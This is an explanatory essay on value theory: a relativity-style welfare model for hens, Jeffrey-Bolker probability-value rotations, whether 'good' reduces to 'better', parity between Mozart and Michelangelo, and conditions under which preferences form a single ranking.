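A proposal in animal ethics uses special relativity to describe this situation. In Einstein's theory, everyone measures the same speed for light, however they are moving, so observers can disagree about the order of two events. They agree when light from the first event could have reached the place of the second before it happened, which means the second event is inside the first one's future light cone. If light couldn't have travelled between the events in time, some observers will find that one came first, some that the other did, and some that they were simultaneous.

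Suppose a man nods, then snaps the fingers of his left hand before light from the nod has reached them. Observers can disagree about whether the nod or the snap came first. He then snaps the fingers of his right hand after light from the left snap has reached them, but before light from the nod has. All observers agree that the right snap came after the left one, but for one observer the left snap was simultaneous with the nod, and for another the right snap was.

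In the welfare model, the nod corresponds to there being no animals, and the other events correspond to options in which animals exist. The observer's part is played by a "welfare frame", which is a way of placing an animal's welfare relative to zero. If an animal's welfare is *w* in one frame, its welfare in another is:

*w′* = (*w* − *v*/*c*²) ÷ (1 − *vw*)

The number *v*, which lies between −*c* and *c*, measures how much the two frames differ. The constant *c*, which is the speed of light in physics, here measures how well defined the animal's zero is. The formula applies to welfare between −1/*c* and 1/*c*, and within that band the sign depends on the frame. A person who can do the thought experiment has a very large *c* and so a very narrow band, while a hen might have a small *c* and a wide band.

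If *c* is 0.1 for a hen, her band runs from −10 to 10. Here are four ways of keeping hens, with made-up welfare levels in three frames:

| | First frame | Second frame (*v* = 0.05) | Third frame (*v* = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farm | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Farm with welfare laws | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Same farm with one more improvement | 2 | −3.3 | 6.4 |
| Sanctuary | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In every frame, the factory farm is worse than no hens and the sanctuary is better. The improved farm always ranks above the unimproved one, because the formula never changes the order of two levels inside the band. Whether life on either of these two farms is worth living depends on the frame.

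In the first frame, the unimproved farm has the same value as non-existence. When *v* is 0.02, the improved farm does instead. Each farm can therefore count as neutral even though the improved one is better in every frame. The person who couldn't compare an apple with an orange had the same pattern of preferences. In effect, the welfare model is complete for comparisons between lives but incomplete for comparisons between some lives and no life.

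### Farmed animals, wild animals and objections

The proposal combines this model with two principles of altruism: do what others want, and don't do what they don't want. Creating an animal whose life is below zero breaks the second principle. Not creating a happy animal breaks neither, because there is no animal to harm. So having no farm animals is not wrong in any frame, whereas keeping hens on either of the two middle farms is wrong in the second frame. The proposal is therefore an argument for replacing animal farming, for example with cultivated meat, rather than reforming it. Another of its arguments is that different hens will be born under a better law than would have been born without it, so we can't easily claim that the law helped any particular hen.

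Because wild animals are already alive, killing them to prevent future suffering would make them worse off in any frame that puts their welfare above zero. Improving their lives avoids that risk, so the proposal favours research into helping wild animals over getting rid of them.

The conclusion about farming depends heavily on the second principle. Someone who thinks it is good to create happy animals could object that abolition would prevent worthwhile lives, since hens on the middle farms have a welfare of about 5 or 6 in the third frame. And if factory farming will continue unless the law changes, the only options may be the factory farm and the improved farm, in which case reform is better in every frame.

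The contrast with wild animals also depends on how a population would end. Killing animals harms those that would otherwise have had good lives, but contraception might end a population without making the existing animals much worse off. If so, a defender of the proposal would need another reason to treat the two cases differently.

The model also fails to distinguish an unknown zero from a non-existent one. If a hen's welfare has a zero that we can't discover, we can treat it like any other unknown fact, estimating how likely her life is to be worth living and weighing the risks. But those probabilities don't describe anything if her welfare has no zero.

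The physics also contributes little. Applied to the sanctuary with *v* at 0.08, the formula would turn a welfare of 20 into −20. The proposal prevents this with a separate rule that welfare outside the band is the same in every frame, so the agreement about clear cases comes from the rule and not from relativity. (Physicists don't need such a rule, because observers agree about the order in time, whereas *w* in the formula stands for time divided by distance.) We could get the same agreements and disagreements more simply by supposing that the hen's zero might lie anywhere between −10 and 10. That would also keep the distance between the two middle farms at 2, whereas the formula changes it to about 1.7 or 1.4. Physicists can measure an observer's speed, but nobody has a way to measure *v* or *c* for a hen.

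### Events as arrows

The relativity formula changes the zero and the distances but keeps the order of levels inside the band. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory allows changes of the same mathematical form for a different reason. Its basic items are events, or propositions, each with both a probability and a value. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, so the value of the swim is the average of its values with and without cramp, weighted by the probability of each if she swims. If there is a 10% chance of cramp, and the swim is worth −20 with cramp and 10 without, its value is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

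Cramp could in turn lead to drowning or not, and so on. Bolker assumed that every event can be divided further, so nothing has a value independent of the person's beliefs about what might follow. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) illustrates how much a finer division can matter with an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. "Divide the orange" looks like a loss to each of them until they notice that one way to divide it gives the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind.

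Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method asks people to compare gambles with whatever odds the experimenter chooses. Some such gambles are impossible, as Broome points out, because a coin toss can't determine tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, a person compares only events, with the probabilities she already gives them. Her preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must also meet two other conditions:

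- **Averaging:** if A and B can't both happen and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies between them.
- **Impartiality:** suppose she likes A and B equally, and we join each of them with a third event that she likes more or less. If "A or C" is then as good as "B or C", A and B must be equally probable, and the test has to give the same answer whichever third event we use.

Bolker proved that numbers for probability and value can represent any preferences that meet these conditions. We can draw each event as an arrow from the origin of a graph. Its horizontal coordinate is the event's probability, *P*, and its vertical coordinate is its probability times its value, *Q*. The event's value is the arrow's slope, *Q* ÷ *P*, so a better event has an arrow with a greater slope. If two events can't both happen, we add their arrows to get the arrow for "one or the other".

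### Rotating the two paths

Suppose a walker at a fork is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In one, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a village worth 0.5. She hasn't decided which way to go, and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25.

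The arrow for going left has a *P* of 0.5. Its *Q* is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.125, so going left is worth 0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 0.25. In the same way, going right has a *Q* of −0.125 and is worth −0.25, so she goes left.

If we now rotate every arrow 30 degrees anticlockwise, the new coordinates are:

*P′* = 0.866*P* − 0.5*Q*

*Q′* = 0.5*P* + 0.866*Q*

For going left, *P′* is 0.3705 and *Q′* is 0.3583, which makes its value about 0.97. For going right, they are 0.4955 and 0.1417, which makes its value about 0.29. The new probabilities of the four combinations add up to only 0.866, but we can divide every *P′* and *Q′* by that number without changing any values:

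| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right to the bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Going left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Going right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Any of the four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

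This is a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. All the events keep their order, so going left is still better than going right, but going right now has a positive value. Adding 0.5 to every value could also have produced that change of sign, but it would have left the distances between values unchanged. Before the rotation, the step from the bandits to the swamp and the step from the village to the city were both 0.5. Now they are about 0.33 and 2.22.

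The rotation also changes the probabilities. Going left was originally no evidence about which world the walker was in, but now it raises the probability of the world with the swamp to about 75%. The city has become much more valuable but also less likely to be at the end of the left path. These changes balance, so she makes the same choice.

In general, the theory allows any change of the form *V′* = (*aV* + *b*) ÷ (*kV* + *m*), as long as *am* is greater than *bk* and the denominator is positive for every event. Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation, and the hens' formula is another example. If *k* is 0, only the unit and zero can be chosen freely, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

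A relative zero can still be kept under these changes. Broome gives the value 0 to the event that is certain to happen, which here is "any of the four", and the permitted changes are then *V′* = *aV* ÷ (*kV* + 1). Since *a* and the denominator are positive, every value keeps its sign. The rotation seemed to change the sign of going right only because it raised the certain event from 0 to 0.58, and going right is still below the certain event. This zero separates news that is better than the walker expected from news that is worse. It doesn't separate good from bad, since a prisoner in hell would give a positive value to a torment slightly milder than he expected.

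### Why every arrow must stay on one side of a line

We can rotate the arrows only so far. The arrow for the city starts at 45 degrees, so rotating it by another 45 degrees would make it vertical, with a probability of 0 and no finite value. Rotating it further would make its probability negative. For every arrow to have a positive probability, all the arrows must lie on the same side of some line through the origin. We can then measure probability at right angles to that line.

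Keeping the arrows on one side of a line also prevents cycles in the order of the events. One event is better than another if its arrow lies anticlockwise of the other's by less than half a turn. If arrows could point in every direction, three of them might point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Each event would then be better than the next, in a cycle like the shopper's boxes of ornaments.

The number of lines that work depends on whether the values have limits. If they have an upper or lower limit, we can tilt the line somewhat, so more than one set of probabilities fits the same preferences. If they have no limit in either direction, some arrows come as close as we like to pointing straight up and others to pointing straight down. Only the vertical line then has all the arrows on one side, so the probabilities are unique and we can choose only the unit and zero of value. Bolker describes the same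 two cases in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. We can't easily tell which case applies to a real person. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for preferences to be unlimited in both directions, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque".

### Is the rotation more than a mathematical trick?

Some readers of the arrow picture doubt that it shows anything about probability or value. Many different functions can represent the same order, and we can split any of them into a numerator and a denominator, but calling the denominator "probability" doesn't make it one. The reply is that the denominator isn't arbitrary, because it has to add up correctly whenever we combine events that can't both happen. But many denominators meet that requirement, and we can't tell from the walker's preferences alone which of them represents her beliefs.

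Finance has a practical example of moving weight between probability and value. Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely, but a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a slump. For small sums, she will make the same trades as someone who values a dollar equally in both cases and thinks a slump has a probability of two thirds. Traders routinely use such adjusted probabilities to price assets, without having to believe they are the true chances. The example therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that beliefs and values are the same thing.

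The walker's new beliefs raise the same doubt. If a fair coin decided which world she is in, and her choice of path has nothing to do with the coin, going left can't be evidence of a swamp. If she told us so, we would reject the rotated probabilities, even though they predict all her choices. London and Mohseni note that direct comparisons of probability are one way to make the numbers unique. The rotation therefore shows how little we can learn from a person's preferences between events, but we may know more about her than those preferences.

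Another objection is that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory favours the wrong act when a choice is evidence for something it doesn't cause. Broome gives the example of two selfish twins who must each act nicely or nastily without knowing what the other will do. One twin gets 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only she is nasty and 0 if only she is nice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they act alike. By the theory, acting nicely is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet she gets more by being nasty whatever the other twin does, and her choice doesn't affect the other's.

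Broome answers by using the theory to judge value but not to make decisions. A person who learned that she was going to act nicely would be right to be pleased, because her twin would probably do the same. Leonard Savage's rival theory keeps the probabilities of the possible worlds separate from the person's actions. It rules out the rotation because it requires people to compare a wider range of gambles, including some that could never take place. Someone willing to make those comparisons recovers a scale with measurable distances, but its unit and zero are still arbitrary.

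## Whether "better" is explained by "good" or "good" by "better"

The zeros in the last few models all came from comparisons, such as with what would have happened otherwise or what the walker expected. When people call a life good, they often seem to mean more than a comparison, but philosophers disagree about whether they do. Some define "good" in terms of "better". Others think that one thing is better than another because it has more goodness, as one parcel is heavier than another because it has more weight.

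The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* compares "good" and "better" with "tall" and "taller". A woman is tall if she is taller than enough people in some comparison class, such as adult women. If "good" works the same way, we can explain it using only the relation "better than" and a comparison class. But many moral philosophers think a complete list of what is better than what would still leave out which things are good.

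### Definitions that start from "better"

In 1919 Brogan, in *The Fundamental Value Universal*, argued that "better" is the one basic notion of value. "A is worse than B" just means that B is better than A, and two things on the scale are equal if neither is better. His other definitions are:

- **Good:** the existence of A is better than its non-existence.
- **Bad:** the non-existence of A is better than its existence.
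- **Indifferent:** the existence of A is better or worse than something, but neither better nor worse than the non-existence of A.

Brogan also argued that "good" can't be basic. If we know only which things are good, indifferent and bad, we can work out that a good thing is better than an indifferent one, and an indifferent thing better than a bad one, but we can't compare two good things with each other. Saying that one of them has more goodness doesn't help, because in Brogan's view that only means it is better.

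Brogan's system assumes that the non-existence of any one thing on the scale is equal in value to the non-existence of any other, which gives everything the same zero. He needs this assumption to explain why a good thing is always better than a bad one. The good thing is better than its non-existence, which is equal in value to the bad thing's non-existence, and that is better than the bad thing.

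Explaining "better" by "good" fails if we call each thing good or bad by comparing it with whatever would be there instead. Suppose a bench is worth 1 and the bare ground it replaced was worth 0, while a playground is worth 2 and the wood it replaced was worth 3. The bench is then good and the playground bad, although the playground is better than the bench.

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed a different definition in 1966. They call a state of affairs indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. The existence of stones might be an example. A state of affairs is good if it is better than some indifferent one, bad if it is worse than some indifferent one, and neutral if it is equal in value to one. This handles absences more plausibly than a definition that calls a state of affairs good whenever it is better than its negation. On that simpler definition, the absence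 of toothache is good, because it is better that nobody has toothache than that somebody does. For Chisholm and Sosa it is only neutral, provided it is no better than the existence of stones.

But they too need all indifferent states to be equal in value. Otherwise, something could be better than one indifferent state and worse than another, and so be both good and bad. And if no state were indifferent, their definition would imply that nothing is good, even if some things were wonderful.

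According to a summary on PhilArchive, Gustafsson argued in 2014 that we can't define the point of indifference in terms of "better" without ruling out some reasonable theories of value. The definition of a word shouldn't settle whether those theories are true. Erik Carlson claimed to avoid the problem with the new definitions in his *‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’* (2014). The title of Gustafsson's 2016 paper, *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’*, suggests that he was not persuaded. Andrés Garcia doesn't define the neutral point by comparison and instead takes a neutral item to be one towards which indifference is fitting, according to a PhilArchive summary of his 2024 paper.

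### One life under five definitions

The definitions can classify the same life differently. Suppose a woman has slightly more pleasure than pain over her life, although her last few months are painful. Her wellbeing is 3, on a scale where a typical life has 20 and an empty life, with no pleasure or pain, has 0. Suppose also that adding a person makes the world better if that person's wellbeing is above 5 and worse if it is below 5.

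| What "her life is good" means | What we compare | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than a typical life | 3 with 20 | Not good |
| It is better for her to live on than to die now | The rest of her life with no more life | Good at first, bad in her last months |
| It is better than an empty life | 3 with 0 | Good |
| Its existence is better than its non-existence (Brogan) | The world with her and the world without her | Bad |
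| It is better than something indifferent (Chisholm and Sosa) | Adding a life at 3 with adding a life at 5 | Bad |

Someone who knew only how all the lives ranked could not fill in the last two rows. She would also need to know that the dividing line is at 5, just as the farmer deciding whether to breed hens needed to know more than which barn was better for them. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, agrees that a ranking of lives isn't enough. We also have to compare a world in which the life is lived with one in which it isn't, but he points out that this is still a judgement about what is better than what.

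### Broome's case against absolute goodness

Broome counts a property as reducible to its comparative if we can replace every statement about the property with one about the comparative that means the same. "The Mississippi is wide" passes this test because it means "The Mississippi is wider than a typical river". "An electron has no width" fails because it means more than "Nothing is narrower than an electron". Width therefore has an absolute zero. If goodness has one, Broome expects it to be somewhere in the middle of the scale, like the point between attractive and repellent things.

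Broome finds a comparison behind each ordinary use of "good" that he considers. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. To call a living person's life good may mean that it is better for her to go on living than to die now. He concludes that if we knew which was better in every possible pair of things, we would know all there is to know about goodness.

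The third row of the table is the hardest case for Broome. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepts that being born can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Yet he thinks that being born may be *good* for her. Broome's best guess is that Parfit means her life is better than an empty one. This sense of "good" doesn't reduce to "better", because its zero comes from the natural zeros of pleasure, pain and whatever else matters in a life.

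Broome replies with a version of G. E. Moore's open-question argument. Suppose someone is unconscious from birth to death. We can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and some people would answer yes. So being empty doesn't by itself make a life neither good nor bad. Broome suggests using "wellbeing" for the quantity that is zero in an empty life, and calling a life good only if it is better that it be lived.

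Broome therefore keeps a natural zero for wellbeing and denies only that it shows whether it is good for a life to be lived. He also argues by elimination, examining each meaning of "good" that he can find, so he hasn't shown that there are no others. A reader who thinks she understands Parfit's "good for her" without any comparison may not give it up.

Broome thinks the search for absolute goodness has misled philosophers about death. Thomas Nagel asked whether it is terrible to die at 82. Broome answers that it is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and that there is nothing more to find out. Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because all good and evil lie in sensation and the dead feel nothing. Nagel replied that some evils are never felt, such as being ridiculed behind one's back.

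Broome thinks Epicurus is wrong even if only pleasure and pain matter. Suppose a computer fault stops someone from learning that she has won a lottery. The fault causes her no pain, but it is bad for her because she would have enjoyed the prize. Death is bad in the same way, by comparison with living longer. This seems a good answer to Epicurus, and it doesn't require a zero point on a scale from good to bad.

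Broome's argument removes only one of the three parts of an absolute scale, the zero. He thinks "better", like any comparative, is transitive as a matter of logic. He also treats *how much* better one thing is than another as a question about "better" and not about "good". Someone who takes "better" as basic can therefore keep a single ranking and measurable distances.

### Better without being good or bad

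Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, asks whether one thing can be better than another when neither has any value of its own. Someone might add a yellow spot to a blank canvas, thinking that neither has any value, and judge that the canvas is now better without thinking it is good. Or you might think an armchair's position is neither good nor bad, then say it is better where your partner has moved it because you can reach the lamp without getting up. If these judgements make sense, "better" can't always mean "has more goodness or less badness".

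One reply is that the change is good, not the canvas. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that the speaker is comparing two canvases, and that it would be odd to compare a canvas with a change. A better reply is that the armchair's new position is good as a means, because reaching the lamp easily is a small convenience. He agrees that this is more plausible than treating the canvas or the chair as good for its own sake. The armchair example is therefore weak evidence. The canvas example is stronger, but only for people who share the judgement about it, and Rønnow-Rasmussen doesn't claim to have settled the question.

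His examples are also a problem for some people who start from "better". In Brogan's system, and in Chisholm and Sosa's, everything on the scale that is neither good nor bad has the same value, so the canvas with the spot couldn't be better than the blank one. The examples fit more easily if there is a range of values between good and bad, like the hens' band. In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Gustafsson (2020) defends a theory of population with such a range, which he calls "undistinguishedness" and adds to goodness, badness and neutrality.

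### Goodness as a property of each thing

On the opposite view, a comparison depends on how good each item already is. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, takes "A is better than B" to mean that A's goodness exceeds B's. The philosopher Michael Huemer agrees and adds that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone, not a relation to something else. On this view, transitivity follows from the meaning of "better" and ordinary logic, because if A has more goodness than B, and B has more than C, then A must have more than C.

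This argument supports a single ranking, because if a thing's goodness doesn't depend on what we compare it with, its place in the ranking doesn't either. The argument doesn't show that goodness has a unit or a zero, since degrees of goodness could have only an order.

But the argument depends on there being such a quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Jon is a better sprinter than Jan and both are excellent, we can't explain this by saying that it is more true of Jon that he is good. We need a quantity that "better" compares, as "taller" compares heights, and it isn't obvious that there is such a thing as can-opener value, which a better can opener has more of. Huemer accepts that there could be a concept of value that depends on the comparison, but denies that our concept of goodness is like that. People who disagree with him about our concept have no reason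 to accept his conclusion.

They usually support their view with examples. In one from Stuart Rachels, the first of a hundred experiences is a year of horrific torture. Each later experience lasts twice as long as the one before and hurts slightly less, so the hundredth is a barely noticeable discomfort that lasts for 2⁹⁹ years. Most people judge each experience to be worse than the one before it, but they also judge the first to be worse than the hundredth, so their judgements form a cycle.

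Huemer has two replies. In the first, he imagines a choice between enduring all the odd-numbered experiences and enduring all the even-numbered ones. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the even-numbered experience in each pair is worse, so the even-numbered collection seems worse. But if we pair the hundredth with the first, the second with the third and so on, the odd-numbered experience is always worse. Each collection can't be worse than the other, so one of the judgements in the cycle must be wrong.

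This reply assumes that making every part of a collection worse makes the whole worse. Moore held that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts, and someone who thinks value depends on what is being compared may also reject the assumption.

Huemer's other reply is that our feelings don't grow in proportion to large quantities. 2⁹⁹ years is about 630 billion billion billion years, and nobody feels a million times more averse to that much discomfort than to a millionth of it. We should therefore distrust the judgement that the year of torture is worse. This reply is more convincing because it explains why that judgement could be mistaken without assuming anything about how values add up.

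### Different comparisons, different factors

In *Rethinking the Good*, Larry Temkin describes the Internal Aspects View, on which a thing's goodness depends only on its own features. He contrasts it with the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter can depend on what we are comparing. For example, duration might matter a great deal when we compare a year of torture with two years of slightly milder torture, but much less when we compare torture with mild discomfort.

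In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield uses an invented relation to show how changing factors can produce a cycle. One person is "more ertnog" than another if she is taller by at least two inches, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and she is heavier. Suppose Ann is 60 inches tall and weighs 150 pounds, Beth is 61 inches and 140 pounds, and Cath is 62 inches and 130 pounds. Ann is more ertnog than Beth, and Beth is more ertnog than Cath, because of weight, but Cath is more ertnog than Ann because of height. The relation depends only on the height and weight of the two people compared, but it isn't transitive.

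Bosco replies that changing factors don't always have this effect. To find out which of several objects has the greatest volume, we might compare two blocks of the same material by weight, two square blocks of the same height by side length, and two waterproof objects by how much water they displace. The results will never form a cycle, because every test measures volume. Temkin's opponents must therefore show that the factors in a moral comparison also measure one underlying quantity, while Temkin needs cases where they plausibly don't.

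His best-known case comes from Parfit's work on population. Here it is with made-up levels of wellbeing:

| Population | First 100 people | Another 100 people | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 each | Don't exist | 1,000 |
| A+ | 10 each | 4 each | 1,400 |
| B | 8 each | 8 each | 1,600 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything. B seems better than A+, because its total is higher and shared equally. By transitivity, B must be better than A. But Temkin suggests that A is better than B when they are the only options, because the first 100 people would each be worse off by 2 in B, and A contains nobody else who could miss out. A person who accepts transitivity and keeps repeating the first two steps will eventually prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives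 are wonderful.

Handfield describes a reply by Alex Voorhoeve, who thinks Temkin has misidentified the options. Option A with A+ as the alternative is different from option A with B as the alternative, just as "pie when there is crème caramel" might be a different dessert from pie alone. The three judgements then concern six options instead of three, so they do not form a cycle. The redescription is not arbitrary here, because whether someone has lost out depends on what else could have happened to her.

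Handfield prefers to leave the options as they are and ask whether "better" is transitive within each menu. Each of Temkin's judgements comes from a different menu of two populations, so they don't show a cycle within any one menu. Handfield thinks transitivity within a menu is the kind we need to choose, because it guarantees that at least one option on any menu is no worse than the rest.

Both replies save transitivity by giving up a single ranking. Suppose that A+ is strictly better than A when they are the only two options, as Temkin thinks it could be in some versions of the case. If all three populations are possible and one of them is best, it must be better than a population that beats it when only those two are available. So A would be better than A+, B would be better than A, or A+ would be better than B. Handfield gives the first two reversals as examples and points out that Temkin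 doesn't rank the populations when all three are available. If Temkin's three judgements are right, "better" depends on which options are available, as the preferences of the diner who switched from pie to brownies did.

### Mozart and Michelangelo

A ranking can also fail because it has gaps, meaning pairs of options that it doesn't rank. Handfield argues that someone who denies that things have their own degrees of goodness, but keeps transitivity, should expect gaps. If a transitive ranking covered every pair, we could number the options in order, and the numbers would serve as degrees of goodness. He would rather accept gaps than cycles, partly because many philosophers already believe in gaps and partly because gaps are easier to defend against money pumps.

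Ruth Chang thinks that some apparent gaps are really a fourth way for two things to compare. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz (2009) presents her example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the better artist. Mozart+ is an imagined Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another requiem and a couple more operas. He is better than Mozart, but he still isn't better than Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, anyone better than Mozart would also be better than Michelangelo, so the two can't be equal. The person who couldn't rank an apple against an orange showed the same pattern.

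Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable. Her argument starts with a sculptor much worse than both of them, who improves by small steps, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly better than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang doesn't think that one small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. She says the two artists are "on a par".

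Rabinowicz doubts the second argument because it resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. "Comparable" may be a vague word that clearly applies to the bad sculptor and clearly doesn't apply to Michelangelo, with no sharp boundary in between. Vagueness might also explain Chang's first argument, if either one artist is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which of these is true. Rabinowicz therefore claims only that parity is possible.

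Rabinowicz's account of what parity would be develops a proposal by Joshua Gert. On this proposal, to call one thing better than another is to claim that rationality requires us to prefer it. Two things are on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either. This explains "better" in terms of what we ought to prefer, so it neither relies on "good" nor treats "better" as basic. To avoid circularity, Rabinowicz takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, not a belief that something is better.

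Gert represented each item by a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counted one item as better than another only if its whole range was higher. This rule fails for Mozart+, a slightly better Mozart. If any strength from 10 to 30 is permissible for Mozart, the range for Mozart+ should be something like 11 to 31. The ranges overlap, so Gert's rule doesn't count Mozart+ as better. His model can't require someone who favours Mozart strongly to favour Mozart+ even more strongly.

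Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, solved this problem by asking which whole orderings of the items are permissible. Here are three permissible orderings of the two artists and slightly improved versions of both:

| Place | First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mozart+ | Michelangelo+ | Mozart+ and Michelangelo+ |
| 2 | Mozart | Michelangelo | Mozart and Michelangelo |
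| 3 | Michelangelo+ | Mozart+ | |
| 4 | Michelangelo | Mozart | |

One item is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering, and two items are equal if they tie in every one. Two items are on a par if the first ranks higher in one permissible ordering and the second ranks higher in another. They are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked. In the table, Mozart+ is better than Mozart, and Michelangelo+ is better than Michelangelo, but every other pair is on a par.

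For any two items, rationality might permit preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, or having no attitude that settles the choice. At least one of these must be permissible, so there are fifteen possible combinations, and parity covers four of them. Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* defines parity using only the relation "better than". If this definition works, someone who takes "better" as basic doesn't need to add parity as a second basic notion.

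The same approach can account for the yellow spot. Rønnow-Rasmussen explains that Rabinowicz calls something weakly neutral if it is permissible to favour it, disfavour it or be indifferent to it. Both canvases could be weakly neutral even if we ought to prefer the one with the spot. Rønnow-Rasmussen isn't sure that being weakly neutral means having no value, since a claim about which attitudes are permissible may already be a claim about value.

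With parity, there is no single ranking of artists by merit, because some pairs have no order. A person can still have her own ranking. Someone who adopts the first ordering can rank all four artists the same way in every context, and nobody could accuse her of a mistake.

In 2009 Rabinowicz acknowledged a weakness in his model that he didn't know how to repair. Transitivity seems to be part of the meaning of "better", but in the model "better" is transitive only because he stipulates that permissible preferences are transitive. That stipulation is a claim about rationality, and a person could doubt it without misunderstanding the word "better".

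Three years later he rebuilt the model to fix the weakness. He started with how strongly a person favours each item by itself, rather than with preferences between two items, and treated a preference as a difference between two degrees of favouring. If someone favours Mozart+ more than Mozart, and Mozart more than Michelangelo, she must favour Mozart+ more than Michelangelo. Preferences are then transitive by definition, for the same reason that Huemer gives for "better". The rebuilt model uses many scales, one for each permissible way of favouring the artists. If the order of two artists differs between scales, neither artist is better.

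## When one ranking for all contexts is a safe assumption

A café owner deciding which cakes to bake needs to know whether his customers will rank two cakes the same way tomorrow, when the display will be different, not whether "better" is more basic than "good". Srivastava and Schrater give three conditions under which they will, at least if people learn their preferences the way their model describes. A customer who fits the model has no fixed value for any cake, but if her history meets the conditions, she chooses as if she had a single ranking.

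The conditions fix only the ranking. They don't give the distances between cakes any meaning or provide a zero that separates good cakes from bad ones. They also leave out continuity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern needed to measure distances. Srivastava and Schrater don't need it because they consider a finite number of options, and we can always number a finite list from worst to best.

### Three conditions on what a person has seen and chosen

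The conditions apply to all the options and contexts in a person's history:

- **Consistency:** if she prefers A to B in one context, she prefers A to B in every context that contains both.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B in one context and B to C in another, she prefers A to C in every context.
- **Balanced exposure:** for any two options, she has met as many contexts with A but not B as contexts with B but not A.

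Consistency matters because the model averages a person's memories from different contexts. If someone preferred salmon in some restaurants and steak in others, which dish has the higher average depends on which restaurants she recalls. The diner who switches to steak when she hears about the frog legs is inconsistent in this way, and so is someone who pays for relief from a medium electric shock only when the other shocks are weak.

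Consistency differs from completeness, although Srivastava and Schrater describe it as the counterpart of completeness. Completeness requires a judgement on every pair of options. A person who has never seen A and B together automatically meets the consistency condition for that pair, even without a judgement on it. Consistency is closer to the rule that adding an option must not reverse a choice between two others.

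Transitivity extends the order to options that the shopper has met in different contexts. It fails when her preferences among three boxes of ornaments form a cycle. Suppose she sees the boxes two at a time, and finds the one she prefers in each pair acceptable 70% of the time and the other 30%. Each box is preferred in one pair and not in the other, so with equal weights all three average 50%. The model then represents her as indifferent between the boxes, although she has a preference in every pair. The cycle alone causes this error, because her preferences are consistent and her exposure is balanced.

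Balanced exposure matters because an option's average includes every context it appeared in, and some contexts are easier to do well in than others. Suppose a shopper sees champagne only at weddings, where the alternative is cider. There she finds champagne acceptable 60% of the time and cider 40%. Her supermarket sells cider next to a lager she dislikes, and there she finds cider acceptable 90% of the time.

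Champagne's score of 0.6 comes only from weddings. If weddings and the supermarket count equally, cider scores 0.65, so the model predicts that she will choose cider at the next wedding, even though she has preferred champagne whenever she could have either. If she has been to the supermarket ten times as often as to weddings, and each visit counts half as much as a wedding, cider's score rises to 0.82.

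In his doctoral dissertation, *A computational investigation of being in the world*, Srivastava (2012) claims that changing how often the contexts occur can always reverse a comparison of this kind. That claim is too strong, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If cider had never been acceptable more than half the time in any context, no number of trips to the supermarket would raise its average above 0.6.

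The conditions are sufficient for a single ranking, but they aren't all necessary, so a single ranking may still hold when one of them fails. For example, if the supermarket counts half as much as the weddings in total, cider scores only 0.57 and champagne stays ahead, although the shopper's exposure is still unbalanced. By contrast, the economist Mark Dean explains in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* that a representation theorem gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so testing the conditions is the same as testing the model.

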